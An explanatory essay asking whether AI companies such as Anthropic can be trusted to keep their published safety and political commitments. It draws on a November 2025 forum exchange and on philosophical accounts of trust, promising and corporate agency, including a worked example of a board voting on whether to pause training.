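# Can an AI company be trusted to keep its safety and political commitments, and what would count as breaking them?

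## What is being asked when people ask whether an AI company can be trusted?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety commitments that set out which tests they will run on a new model, which abilities they would consider dangerous, and which protections they will have in place before they train or release a model with those abilities. They also take public positions on legislation, military uses of their products and how their own boards should work. They began doing most of this voluntarily. Much of it concerns what a company will do later, under commercial pressure and out of public view, so employees, legislators, customers and investors keep asking whether a given company will do what it said. They usually phrase this as a question about trust.

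### An exchange in November 2025

On 28 November 2025 Mikhail Samin published a post that called Anthropic untrustworthy. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and have presented it from the start as a company focused on safety research. Samin argued that its leaders had misled investors and staff about how far they would push AI capabilities, weakened the company's safety policy without announcing the changes, and lobbied against the kind of regulation they praised in public. He relied partly on published documents and partly on unnamed sources.

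An Anthropic employee who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) replied in the comments that he still thought Anthropic was a good place to work on making AI safer. He said he had private information that pointed away from Samin's conclusions, and he found many of the citations slanted. He also kept a written list of red lines that would make him resign.

A reader then asked him a narrower question, setting aside whether Anthropic does more good than harm and whether working there is worthwhile. Would he explicitly deny that the company, "as an entity", cannot be trusted to reliably fulfil all the safety and political claims it makes or has made? The reader accepted that a trustworthy company may change course when circumstances change, but wanted to know whether Anthropic could be trusted in the way one trusts a person who does not break a promise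 without explaining, to those who received it, why it no longer binds or why the act does not break their trust.

This standard is mild in that the reader asked only for an explanation, whereas normally a promise can be set aside only if the person who received it agrees. Taken literally, even a poor explanation would pass. The standard is also strict, because the explanation has to reach the people to whom the promise was made. A company that posts a new version of a policy with an old sentence missing has not explained the change. The reader also set a very wide scope by including "all" the company's safety and political "claims", many of which are not promises.

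Nobody in the thread answered directly. Other readers put versions of the same question to the employee. One asked whether his not resigning meant that, to his knowledge, Anthropic's leaders had never lied about anything substantial. The closest reply came from an employee of OpenAI, the competitor that makes ChatGPT, who rejected the claim that either company was untrustworthy. This commenter wrote that leaders of every AI company had revised their views as circumstances changed, and that this was to be expected in a field where people keep learning. As an example, the commenter said OpenAI had once expected never to have more than 200 employees. The commenter then said that the comments were the wrong place to argue about it.

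Little follows from the Anthropic employee's silence. He had opened by saying he was tired of such threads, and one employee may well feel unable to answer for a whole company. The OpenAI reply is more useful because it shows how easily people can end up answering a different question. The reader had already granted that companies change their minds, and was asking whether they explain themselves to the people affected when they do. A wrong guess about future headcount has no bearing on that.

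### Safety frameworks, and who acts for a company

Most of the commitments at issue are in safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Typically, a company identifies abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, and defines a threshold for each. It tests its models against these thresholds during development. When a model reaches one, the company must have certain protections in place, such as stronger security around the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) or filters on what the model will answer. If the protections are not ready, the framework may call for a delay or a pause. Anthropic published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed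 with similar documents. Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026.

Some critics object to what these documents cover. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argued in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic had focused since its first safety policy on possible catastrophes and had neglected the harm that present systems can do. That part of her complaint would apply even if Anthropic had kept every word of the policy, so it is separate from the dispute about trust, though people often confuse the two in public argument.

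The political side is more scattered, consisting of testimony, letters about bills, essays by chief executives and statements about corporate structure. In July 2023, for example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the United States Senate that the law should require testing and auditing of AI models at regular points during training. Legislators can learn from such a statement what the company favours, but it is a further claim that the company has promised to support such a law when someone drafts one.

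Particular people are behind each of these documents and statements. A board of directors appoints the chief executive and can normally dismiss him. Executives decide what to build and when to release it, and they do most of the public speaking. Staff write and run the tests, so they often know first whether the company is meeting a commitment. Investors supply the money and can have influence without any formal right to it. Amodei has acknowledged that the prospect of their investing again gives them "some soft power". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of the company's directors. When somebody says "Anthropic promised", they may mean a policy the board approved, a remark on a podcast, or something said privately to a prospective investor. These differ a good deal in how far they can bind the company.

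### Promises, commitments, statements of intent and predictions

A promise puts the person who makes it under an obligation, to the person who receives it, to do what was said. AI companies sometimes make statements that closely fit this description. In July 2024 it became public that Anthropic had asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, replied that if any of them wanted to raise safety concerns, Anthropic "will not enforce the non-disparagement agreement". He was addressing identifiable people about something entirely within the company's power, and a former employee might well have relied on his statement in deciding to speak out. If the company had then sued that employee, it would have wronged them in particular. *The possibility of sustaining trust* (Baier, 1994) treats promise-breaking as one case of a wider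 wrong, the betrayal of trust that one has encouraged, and the former employee could have complained of exactly that.

AI companies themselves use the word "commitment" for what they publish. In October 2023, Anthropic's RSP included the sentence "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models." (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for its graded safeguards.) The sentence is worded as a promise, and the act is specific enough for an outsider to check, but it doesn't specify to whom the commitment was made. It might have been made to the public, to governments, to employees who joined because of it, or to rival companies that Anthropic hoped would copy it. Without knowing which, we can't say who could release Anthropic from the commitment, or who was owed an explanation when the company changed the text. Calling a statement a commitment therefore doesn't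 settle whether it is a promise.

A statement of intent reports what the speaker now plans and doesn't by itself create an obligation to others. An example is "We aim to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", from Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023). A company can later give up an aim without wronging the people who read about it, but if it didn't have the aim when it published the statement, it lied to them.

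Predictions are weaker still. A forecaster who turns out wrong has made a mistake about the world and owes other people at most an admission of it. For example, OpenAI believed early on that it would never have more than 200 employees, and then it grew past that number. But forecasts about oneself sound like plans, so a company that changes its plan can easily claim the plan was only a forecast.

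You can't always tell from wording alone which of these groups a sentence belongs to. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and wrote, "We are dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date". This is worded as a report of something already under way, but many readers reasonably took it as a commitment, because it gave a quantity and a period of four years, and researchers deciding whether to join the team could rely on both.

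In a harder case from Samin's post, several people who spoke with Amodei in Anthropic's early years came away believing that the company would not release models more advanced than the best its competitors had already released. At least one of them, an early investor, took this to be a commitment. Another person recalled some Anthropic employees later saying that it had been a priority at the time but never an explicit policy. Both sides roughly agree about what Anthropic's leaders wanted in those years, but they disagree about whether anyone outside the company was entitled to hold it to that.

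### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" often means simple expectation, as when people trust that the car will start or that the ice will hold. Faulkner, who gives both examples in *Testimony and Trust*, calls this the predictive sense of the word. To trust in this sense is to rely on something and believe that things will turn out as hoped. If the ice breaks, the skater has reason to be disappointed but not to feel betrayed.

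Philosophers who distinguish a stronger sense of trust usually begin with Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In her best-known example, Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had only relied on his routine. In Baier's account, to trust someone is to depend on that person's good will. Her first approximation of trust was "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People often rely on someone and trust them at the same time. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and may also trust him to want his customers unharmed. A customer who loses that trust may still have to buy food there.

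Many people are in the same position with AI companies as the customers are with the shopkeeper. A firm that has built its product on Claude or ChatGPT may count on the supplier's fear of bad publicity to keep its data safe, and never ask whether the supplier wishes it well. A government may prefer inspectors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others, and leave them no room to prove themselves trustworthy, may rely on them but do not trust them. The public might get much of what it wants from AI companies through this kind of supervised reliance, without trusting them.

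In 1994, Richard Holton shifted the focus from the motives of the trusted person to the attitude of the person who trusts. He described trust as reliance from the "participant stance". The phrase goes back to P. F. Strawson's contrast between treating someone as a party to a relationship, whose conduct can appropriately provoke resentment or gratitude, and treating them as an object to manage or predict. When I trust a friend to do something, I am ready to feel betrayed if she doesn't and grateful if she does. I may swear at a car that breaks down, but I do not seriously think that it has betrayed me.

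A later paper, *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, questions Baier and Holton's shared assumption that trust is a form of reliance, because reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. If a hospital can find only one supplier of a system it needs, the lack of alternatives is an excellent reason to rely on that supplier but no reason to trust it. By the same reasoning, wide use of an AI company's products should not be taken as a sign that people trust the company.

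Katherine Hawley proposed a third account in 2014. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she denied that motives or good will distinguish trust from mere reliance, and held that trust requires a commitment from the person trusted. Suppose a colleague misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work, and I get into the habit of eating the leftovers. I rely on the leftovers, but I do not trust the colleague to feed me, because the colleague never committed to doing so. Now suppose we enjoy eating together, my colleague tells me what tomorrow's lunch will be, and I say how much I look forward to it. If this amounts to a commitment, I may reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology when the food does not arrive.

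Hawley used "commitment" much more broadly than AI companies do. In her sense, a commitment can be implicit or explicit, weighty or trivial, and can come with a role that a person never asked for. A company that recruits staff by presenting itself as more careful than its rivals may therefore have taken on a commitment that appears in none of its published policies. Her account also distinguishes distrusting someone from deciding not to rely on them. I do not rely on a colleague to bring me lunch, but I do not distrust her for failing to bring it if she never offered. Trust and distrust both make sense only where someone has a commitment to live up to, so calling someone untrustworthy accuses them of falling short in a way that calling them unpredictable does not.

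Hawley's account is more practical than Baier's for AI companies because it doesn't require establishing whether a corporation has good will. Investigators can start with what the company undertook, and towards whom, then check whether it did it. However, all three accounts were developed around dealings between people, and Hawley herself was sceptical about trust in groups, as Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups*. A commenter under Samin's post similarly called it "sort of a type error" to speak of trusting Anthropic or not. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Trust* that people regularly confuse interpersonal trust with social trust, the kind that lets a roomful of strangers sit together without fear, and that the corporations in control of AI will exploit the confusion.

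### Dishonesty, poor judgement and inability to deliver

People who say they distrust an AI company may have different failings in mind. Samin mostly alleged dishonesty. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders say one thing to some audiences and the opposite to others, and that they justify each change of policy with reasons that sound right. If that is true, listeners can no longer take any of the company's assurances as a guide to what its leaders believe.

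Someone can be completely honest and still have poor judgement. The commenter who spoke of a type error was far more worried than Anthropic's leaders about AI systems turning out badly misaligned, and thought it plausible that, given ambiguous evidence of the problem, they would go ahead and build more powerful models. The commenter added that this "has nothing to do with whether they're honest". Baier gives an example of the same failing, in which a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts to paint it. The babysitter means well and hides nothing, but has misjudged how much discretion the parents gave along with the care of their child for an evening.

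Some companies mean what they say but cannot do it. One commenter thought that outsiders underestimate how many things the leaders of an AI company are handling at once, and how easily a broadly trustworthy person neglects a few of them. Another listed ways in which Anthropic might harm its own mission without any plot: staff who care less about the mission and work without enough oversight, incompetence, lapses in a large organisation that are no one person's fault, and ordinary selective, self-serving reporting, which does not feel like deception to the person doing it. This last problem falls somewhere between incompetence and dishonesty, and it may be the most common of the four.

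These distinctions matter to the standard that the reader proposed in November 2025. A dishonest company fails it almost by definition, since a false explanation is not the one the promisees were owed. A company with poor judgement can pass if its leaders tell everyone concerned, openly and in good time, why they think an old promise no longer binds, even if they are quite wrong. A company that cannot deliver can also pass if it admits this to the people who were counting on it, though one that had to do so every few months would have been promising too freely. The standard therefore tests whether a company deals honestly with the people it made promises to. Someone deciding whether to leave a dangerous technology in the company's hands would also want to know whether it has good judgement and can deliver what it promises.

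### Untrustworthy by what standard?

One of the sharpest objections to Samin's post was to its headline, and it left most of his facts undisputed. A commenter, who disclosed that about two-thirds of their net worth was in OpenAI shares, called "Anthropic is untrustworthy" an "extremely low-resolution claim". The commenter asked whether Anthropic was untrustworthy compared with other AI companies, companies in general, or people in general. They argued that good criticism names a standard of behaviour and shows where the conduct falls short of it. Samin answered that a system can have many parts and still deserve a simple description. The commenter replied that calling an organisation untrustworthy, like calling a person unreliable, treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question.

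The critic's point is largely sound, regardless of their financial interest. Baier offers a way to meet it. She analysed trust as a three-part relation, in which one party trusts another with a particular thing the first party values. The question of whether Anthropic is trustworthy is therefore incomplete, because it does not specify who is trusting the company or with what. A customer may sensibly trust it with confidential documents, while a legislator doubts its account of a bill and an employee doubts that it would stop training a model when its own policy required it to. Each needs different evidence, and answering one of their questions does not answer the others.

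The verdict can also depend on what the company is compared with. A company may look good next to its competitors only because they are worse, and Samin himself wrote that the other leading AI companies were worse. Comparing it with companies in general also sets a low bar. One participant in the thread thought it unrealistic, in any industry, to take the statements of a company's leaders at face value. On that view, finding Anthropic untrustworthy would not distinguish it much from other companies. The reader who questioned the employee instead applied the standard people ordinarily expect of each other, which is more demanding than either comparison. Another commenter conceded that such a standard was unrealistic for AI companies under present competition, but denied that it was unrealistic for companies in general, citing financial auditing, where a firm that loses its reputation for honesty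 can soon go out of business.

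## Is it a category error to say that a company promises or can be trusted?

Comparing an AI company with auditors, or with people, assumes that a company is the sort of thing that can be honest or keep its word. Some reject this assumption because they think a company is not an agent and so cannot make a promise. Others accept that companies act, but think the kind of trust that can be betrayed has no place in dealings with them.

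Gilbert Ryle made the phrase "category mistake" familiar to philosophers with *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In one of his examples, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects another building, whereas the university is the way everything he has seen is organised. Someone who pictures Anthropic as another person alongside Dario Amodei and the staff makes the same kind of mistake. But the visitor would also be wrong to conclude that no university exists to admit students or award degrees. Oxford does both through people who hold certain offices and follow certain rules. The question is whether an organisation can make a promise in the same way, or whether promising, like having a headache, requires a person.

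### Is there anyone there to make the promise?

The commenter who called it "sort of a type error" to trust Anthropic or not was borrowing a programming term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of data, such as dividing a word by a number. The commenter's reason was that Anthropic consists of executives, employees, board members, members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, contractors and investors, who each influence different things the company does. For example, the people who decide whether to train a larger model may have no part in drafting a letter about a state bill. Someone who forms a good opinion of "Anthropic" from its published safety research may carry that opinion over to its lobbying, even though the research is not evidence of how the company lobbies.

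The same point raises a problem for promises. Anthropic's 2023 policy said the company would define ASL-4 evaluations before training ASL-3 models. Some employees drafted that sentence and the company's leaders adopted it. Some of those people may have left since then, and many others have joined who never said any such thing. If none of these people personally promised to define the evaluations, nobody seems to have made the promise, even though the sentence is worded as one.

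Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, gave the standard version of this argument in 1983. He held that a person is morally responsible for an act only if it originates in that person, who forms the intention and carries it out by moving their own body. A company does neither. When it releases a model, some people decide to release it and others type the commands, so the responsibility is theirs. The same would apply to a promise, since people intend it, write it down, and later keep or break it.

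In 2003 Velasquez returned to the subject in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, where he traced a core argument for separate corporate agents to the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole must be true of its parts. Defenders of corporate agency often point out that we can say things about a company that we can't say about any of its members, and infer that the company must be a further agent. But a choir sings in four-part harmony, which no single member can do, and nobody concludes that there is an extra singer. In a 2015 book against corporate moral agency, David Rönnegard argued similarly that only persons form intentions and act on them, and that a company can't choose its own aims because people always choose them for it.

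Peter French gave the best-known argument for the other side in 1979. He argued that a corporation has an "internal decision structure", made up of its organisation chart and the rules by which its members recognise a decision as the corporation's own. Suppose an engineer at an AI company starts a training run out of curiosity. The next week she types the same commands to start another, but this time the safety team has reported, the responsible executive has signed, and everyone has checked the decision against company policy. French would say that only the second run was the company's act, because only that one went through its decision structure and served its policy. He thought it proper to say that the company acted for its own reasons, and so intentionally.

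French's account helps distinguish a company's acts from the private acts of people who work there. It is less convincing as a reply to Velasquez, who could agree that the second run deserves a different description and still ask who had the intention, apart from the engineer and her managers. French also claimed more than he needed when he called corporations "full-fledged moral persons" with the usual rights and duties. A company could make a promise, just as it can owe a debt, without being a person in every other way.

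### Three directors vote on a pause

Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a stronger reply in *Group Agency* (2011). Their argument begins with a problem about voting. Suppose an AI company's safety framework requires a pause in training if a model has passed a danger threshold and its safeguards are inadequate. The company's three directors all accept the framework and have read the same test results, but they disagree about the results.

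| | Has the model passed the threshold? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should the company pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Although each director's views are consistent, the board's are inconsistent if it decides every question by majority vote. It holds that the model has passed the threshold, that the safeguards are inadequate, that the company must pause whenever both are true, and that the company should not pause.

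Legal scholars first noticed the pattern in courts. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) includes a case that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager published ten years earlier, in which three judges must decide whether to order a retrial. Either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession would be enough. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it.

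The judges' case matters to anyone drafting a safety framework, because whether a policy joins its conditions with "and" or "or" can determine which way of voting is more cautious. Suppose the policy requires a pause if either the security around the model's weights or the filter on its answers is inadequate. One director doubts only the security, another doubts only the filter, and the third is happy with both. The board pauses if it votes directly on a pause, but carries on if it votes on each ground and follows the results. Under the original policy, which required both conditions, voting on the grounds led to a pause and voting directly did not.

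Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can decide the conclusion by majority vote, or it can vote on the premises and accept whatever follows from them. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) quotes Pettit as saying that the first method means "sacrificing collective rationality for the sake of responsiveness to individuals", and the second means the reverse.

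Changing the voting rule won't solve the board's problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that when a group has to judge two claims and their conjunction, no rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers while meeting three conditions that look reasonable. The rule must work for any combination of consistent individual opinions, give every member's opinion equal weight, and settle each question only by the members' opinions on that question, in the same way for every question. If our three directors required unanimity, for instance, they would avoid contradicting themselves, but they would reach no view on any of the three questions, and staff who need to know whether to start a training run would have no answer.

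The board has to give something up, and if it wants to stay consistent, it will usually drop the requirement that its position on a pause match what most directors think. If it votes on the premises, it gets a pause that two of the three directors oppose. Now suppose the policy has a third condition, that no quick repair is available, and each director rejects a different one of the three conditions. Every condition passes by 2 to 1, so the policy requires a pause even though no director believes it does.

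A company is more likely to contradict itself when it makes related decisions at different times. It may adopt its framework one year, judge the following spring that a model has passed a threshold, and find that summer that its safeguards have fallen short. If someone asks in the autumn whether to pause, those decisions imply an answer, even if different people made them. The company's leaders can follow the record, openly revise part of it, or contradict it. If they contradict it often enough, outsiders can't rely on what the company says.

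### Is consistency enough to make an agent?

List and Pettit concluded that groups which deal with these dilemmas are agents in their own right. According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, they hold that real groups respond as an agent would, by preserving the group's rationality, and bear responsibility as a result. Their view relies on an account of agency in which something is an agent if treating it as one lets us explain and predict its behaviour better. For example, the directors of two AI companies could have exactly the same opinions about the same model, yet one company could pause and the other continue because one board votes on premises and the other on conclusions. An observer who knew only the directors' opinions could not tell which company would pause.

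Critics reply that an observer who knew the directors' opinions and the voting procedure could predict both decisions without assuming any agent besides the directors. This is true, but it doesn't show that the company isn't an agent. A neurologist might in principle predict what a person will do from the state of that person's brain, and we would still say that the person decided. Outsiders hardly ever know how each director votes, so they predict what the company will do from what it has published and what it did last time, much as they would with a person.

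Strategic voting is a more serious difficulty. Director B thinks the model has passed the threshold but doesn't want a pause. If the board votes on premises, B can prevent a pause by voting "no" on whether the model has passed the threshold, and the board then rejects that premise by 2 to 1. The company's official position is then that the model is below the threshold, although two of its three directors believe the opposite. If a company's members regularly voted like this, its official judgements would be consistent, but they would reflect the outcomes the members wanted rather than the evidence. The company would be a poor agent, and its safety reports would mislead anyone who took them for its considered view.

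Some sceptics accept that a small body such as a board may be an agent, but deny that this shows anything about the whole company. They argue that three people can talk until they agree on a position, but thousands of employees can't. The reply has to be that the rest of the company needn't take part in the reasoning, provided its conduct follows from the result. If the board decides to pause a training run and the run stops, the company has paused. If the run continues because nobody told the engineers or because they ignored the decision, the board was an agent but the company was not acting as one. Whether a company acts as an agent may therefore vary between companies. It may also vary within one company, because training decisions pass through a formal procedure and activities such as lobbying may not.

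Consistency is not enough for group agency, since a spreadsheet can be consistent too. List and Pettit also require a group to form judgements about the world, to have aims, and to be able to act on the two together. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) added conditions that bear directly on promising. The members must be organised to pursue shared goals flexibly as circumstances change, and must knowingly go along with the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or of a "constructed voice". A procedure for voting on premises would be one way to construct such a voice. Pettit argued that a group organised in this way becomes able to make and honour commitments.

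An AI company could meet these conditions. Its staff test a model and report the results, its executives or board compare the results with the framework, and the rest of the company mostly goes along with their decision, including people who think it is wrong. The company can say in advance, through someone it has authorised, what it will do if a test comes out a certain way. If the test does come out that way, the company can count its earlier statement as a reason when deciding what to do. That seems to be all that promising requires of the promisor, apart from having a mind in the full sense.

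Velasquez and Pettit disagree mainly about whether a mind in the full sense is required. Velasquez holds that an intention is a state of a conscious person, and that a company has intentions only figuratively. For Pettit, it is enough that something functions as an intention does, such as by fixing later conduct and ruling out incompatible plans. A voting table can't settle that argument about minds, but promising seems to depend mostly on these functions. A person who receives a promise gains a claim on what the other party does, and can rely on the promise while knowing very little about what goes on inside that party.

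In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit further argues that corporations are fit to be held responsible for what they do. He reasons that corporations are conversable agents, and that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible. An agent is conversable, roughly, if others can put reasons to it and get replies that it will stand by.

Someone who replied to the type-error comment reached much the same position without drawing on philosophy. The writer agreed that it is a type error to treat a corporation, a government or a country as a single coherent individual, because predicting what it will do requires breaking it down into factions and people. But the writer strongly disagreed that it is an error to treat a company as something one can trust or distrust, because a company makes decisions and people can either trust it to do what it says or not. The writer added that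 a democracy may be unable to keep its promises even if every individual in it can, since trustworthiness may be lost when a group combines its members' preferences. In the example of the three directors, each is sincere and consistent, but their board can still announce a policy in January and contradict it in June. Someone, apparently the first commenter, answered that the two of them didn't really disagree, except about some of the evidence against Anthropic.

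### Friends and services

Schneier accepts that companies act, but he argues that people place the wrong kind of trust in them. In his account, people behave in a trustworthy way because of their morals, concern for their reputation, the law, and security technology. Morals and reputation work from person to person and support the interpersonal trust we have in friends. Laws and technology compel good behaviour from strangers and support social trust, which means reliability and predictability. You can ask a friend to take a parcel across town or pay the post office to do it, but only the post office can do this for millions of strangers.

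Schneier argues that we make a category error when we think of corporations as friends rather than services, and that we do so because we use the word "trust" for both. In an earlier version of the talk, he said that we sometimes mistake an organisation for its spokesperson, and that companies encourage this with mascots and social media accounts with personalities. He expects AI to make the confusion worse, because the product itself now talks like a person.

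Schneier's warning is a good one for anyone inclined to feel warmly towards an AI company because its chief executive writes thoughtful essays or its chatbot is kind. But it doesn't follow that companies can't make promises. If the post office loses a parcel, the sender won't feel as she would if a friend had thrown it away. Still, she has more to complain about than a wrong forecast. The post office took her money and agreed to deliver the parcel, so she can demand an explanation. Schneier's division between friends and services leaves little room for promises between strangers. A published safety commitment, if it is a promise at all, is a promise between strangers.

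Schneier also says that corporations are "precisely as immoral as they can get away with". If that were true of every company, we could learn from a company's promise only what it expected others to force it to do. But this is a claim about how companies behave, and it does not follow from their being organisations. Each company's record could support it or count against it. In the earlier talk, he said that the law and reputation hold corporations back, yet he had put reputation on the interpersonal side of his distinction. An AI company that keeps an expensive promise because it wants staff and customers to believe its next one would be hard to place on either side.

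### Hawley's doubts about trust in groups

Katherine Hawley, whose account of trust rests on commitments, discussed organisations in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017). She argued that we would lose much less if we stopped distinguishing trust from reliance for groups than if we did so for individuals. People who think groups can be trustworthy, she claimed, now have to show why we need the idea of a trustworthy group. She explicitly left open whether groups can be trustworthy, although later writers describe her as a sceptic about trust in groups.

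Hawley began with what groups say. A person who asserts something takes responsibility for its truth, and we can resent them for lying. A spokesperson instead takes on the job of speaking for the group, and does it well by saying what the group has settled on. Hawley suggested treating a group's statement like a reading from a complex machine. We can hold the designers, operators and maintainers responsible for keeping the machine accurate without supposing that any of them asserts what the dial shows. An AI company's report that a model passed its safety tests would be such a reading.

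Hawley thought that when we get angry with companies, we could more appropriately direct that anger at people, even if we don't know who they are. You resent whoever writes graffiti on your front door in a way that you don't resent the wind for blowing litter into your garden. She considered lobbying groups and public relations agencies, where the staff may do their jobs well exactly when the group misleads people. She said we can resent whoever set up such a group or keeps it going. If no individual is at fault, we can still be angry about living in a society whose important institutions are unreliable.

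Hawley's last argument was that we need to distinguish trustworthiness from reliability in individuals because people have no general duty to be reliable. The headteacher of a school near her office let the children out noisily at midday, which reminded Hawley to have lunch, but the headteacher would not have betrayed anyone by keeping them in one day. We need the language of trustworthiness to pick out the respects in which people do have a duty to be reliable. With institutions, we can simply require reliability in whatever matters to us, "or at least we can require this of our public institutions".

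That qualification matters a great deal for AI companies because they are private. Much of their safety frameworks is voluntary, and outsiders had no general right to demand it before the companies published it. In this respect, an AI company is more like the headteacher than like a public hospital. We need some way to separate what it has undertaken to do from what it merely happens to do, and Hawley used the language of trustworthiness to draw that distinction among individuals.

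Redirecting blame from the company to individuals can also leave no one to blame. Suppose a board adopts a policy of giving staff a year's notice before it weakens any safeguard, and a safety researcher turns down another job because of it. Over the next two years all the directors retire, and the new board drops the policy without notice. The old directors kept their commitment for as long as they held office, and the new ones never made one. The researcher may find no individual who broke a promise to her, yet she may still reasonably say that the company did. Hawley could answer that the new directors took over a responsibility along with their seats, like new operators of an old machine. But that would be a responsibility to keep the company's word, which is hard to describe without supposing that the company gave it.

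### Later defences of trust in groups

Paul Faulkner argued in 2018 that groups can be trusted, but Bennett gives the fullest answer to Hawley on her own terms. He accepts that she shifted the burden of proof and concedes that resentment towards a company may be misplaced. He then tries to distinguish trust from reliance without appealing to resentment. On his account, trusting someone to do something means being confident that a commitment will motivate them to do it.

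Two of his examples show that we already distinguish between relying on an institution and trusting it. A corrupt politician may rely on the courts and the police to be too incompetent to catch him, but it would be odd to say that he trusts them. Someone who disapproves of drug companies may rely on their desire for profit to produce a vaccine quickly, without trusting them. In both cases the person expects the institution to behave in a certain way, but not because of something it is committed to.

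According to Bennett, anything we trust must be able to take on commitments, understand and act on them, and respond to reasons that others give it. He thinks many organisations have all three abilities. A company that runs a factory takes on an obligation to meet pollution limits, and we expect it to know those limits and act on them. Members of a trade union can argue with the union about how best to pursue its aims, and sometimes change what it does.

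He also uses the factory to answer Hawley's comparison with a machine. A neighbour who worries about pollution can test the waste water herself, read the figures the company has submitted to the regulator, or believe what the company says. Someone who wonders whether an AI model is dangerous can likewise test the model, study the evaluation results that the developer publishes, or believe the developer's statement that it is safe. Only the last choice makes her depend wholly on words that the developer chose. She knows the developer might have chosen them to mislead her, whereas a machine with a faulty dial can't mislead her deliberately.

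Bennett thinks the neighbour's confidence in the factory is sometimes really confidence in the people who run it, but not always. We can stay confident in an institution when its staff change, or when we know nothing about them. We can also think well of everyone who works there and still expect the organisation to let us down, because its internal workings will thwart them.

I think Bennett has the better side of the argument about whether a company is the kind of thing that can be trusted, but his case leaves a gap for AI companies. His clearest evidence that companies take on commitments comes from contracts and regulations, where someone else can say what the company owes. A voluntary safety framework may be neither, so although Bennett shows that a company can commit itself, a critic of Anthropic or OpenAI would still have to show that a particular sentence committed the company.

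We can also trust something without holding any view about its commitments or good will. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an unquestioning attitude* (2022) describes this as relying on something while suspending deliberation about whether it is reliable. We can trust things that are not people in this way too. The type-error commenter described something close to it at Anthropic, writing that many staff took the leadership at its word to an extent that damaged their understanding of the risks from AI. If so, trust in the company was already having effects, whichever theory of groups is correct.

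### Does a company need feelings to owe something?

Another argument starts from what we want when we blame someone. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed 11 workers and badly damaged the Gulf of Mexico, and many people were furious with BP. According to some philosophers whom Bennett discusses, people who are angry in this way want the wrongdoer to acknowledge what it did, and real acknowledgement involves feeling something of the victims' pain. Matthew Baddorf holds that only a being with experiences can understand a wrong in the way that satisfies blame. David Shoemaker stresses that shared suffering helps move people to make amends. BP had no experiences, so on this view being angry with it was more like being angry with a malfunctioning machine.

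Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply that a company can have something that works as guilt does, even if it feels nothing. Signs of this might be that the company recognises it did wrong, gives that recognition weight in its decisions, and changes what it does and how it treats the people it harmed. Sareh Pouryousefi and Jonathan Tallant have used data on attitudes to British banks to argue that people are commonly angry with the banks themselves and not just with bankers. But people might be mistaken, so the fact that this anger is common doesn't by itself show that it is appropriate.

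For promises, we can separate owing something from being a fit object of anger. A man who borrows money and feels no guilt still has to pay it back. The lender's claim seems to depend on what the borrower undertook and whether he could understand it and act on it, not on what he is capable of feeling. So even if a company could never feel guilt, as the man could, it could still owe what it promised. Pettit (2016), in *Corporate Realities and Democratic Ideals*, sets similar conditions for moral responsibility in general. An agent must be able to judge which options are right or wrong, and to act on those judgements. He thinks corporate bodies can do both, and he doesn't mention feelings.

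A company without feelings could meet most of the everyday standard, which requires only an explanation. Its leaders can find out who was relying on a commitment, tell them that it is changing, give the real reasons and offer to make up for any loss. An apology might seem insincere if nobody at the company was sorry, but the explanation could still be true and reach the right people in time for them to act.

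### What remains if the sceptics are right

If Velasquez is right that only people make promises, "Anthropic promised" is shorthand for what certain people said, and strictly speaking the company itself could not break a promise. But we could still compare the published words with the company's later conduct, just as passengers can check whether trains run on time even though a timetable isn't a promise.

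The type-error commenter went on to make this kind of judgement. The commenter wrote that some people are trustworthy in the sense that what they say makes it easy to guess what they will do in a wide variety of situations. The commenter said this was definitely not true of Anthropic, partly because it is hard to take any company literally and partly because Anthropic's leaders cared less about being truthful than some people do. Someone can therefore reject talk of trusting a company and still have a firm opinion about how reliable its statements are.

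One way to measure how far a company can be trusted is to ask whether its word adds anything to what people already knew. If an AI company says it will protect its model weights from thieves, and it would have done so anyway to protect its business, then keeping that commitment is little evidence that it will keep the next one. Keeping a commitment is better evidence when the company had something to gain by breaking it. When a company quietly deletes one commitment, readers have less reason to count on the others, because they can't tell which will go next. If it explains the change, they can judge whether the same reason would apply elsewhere.

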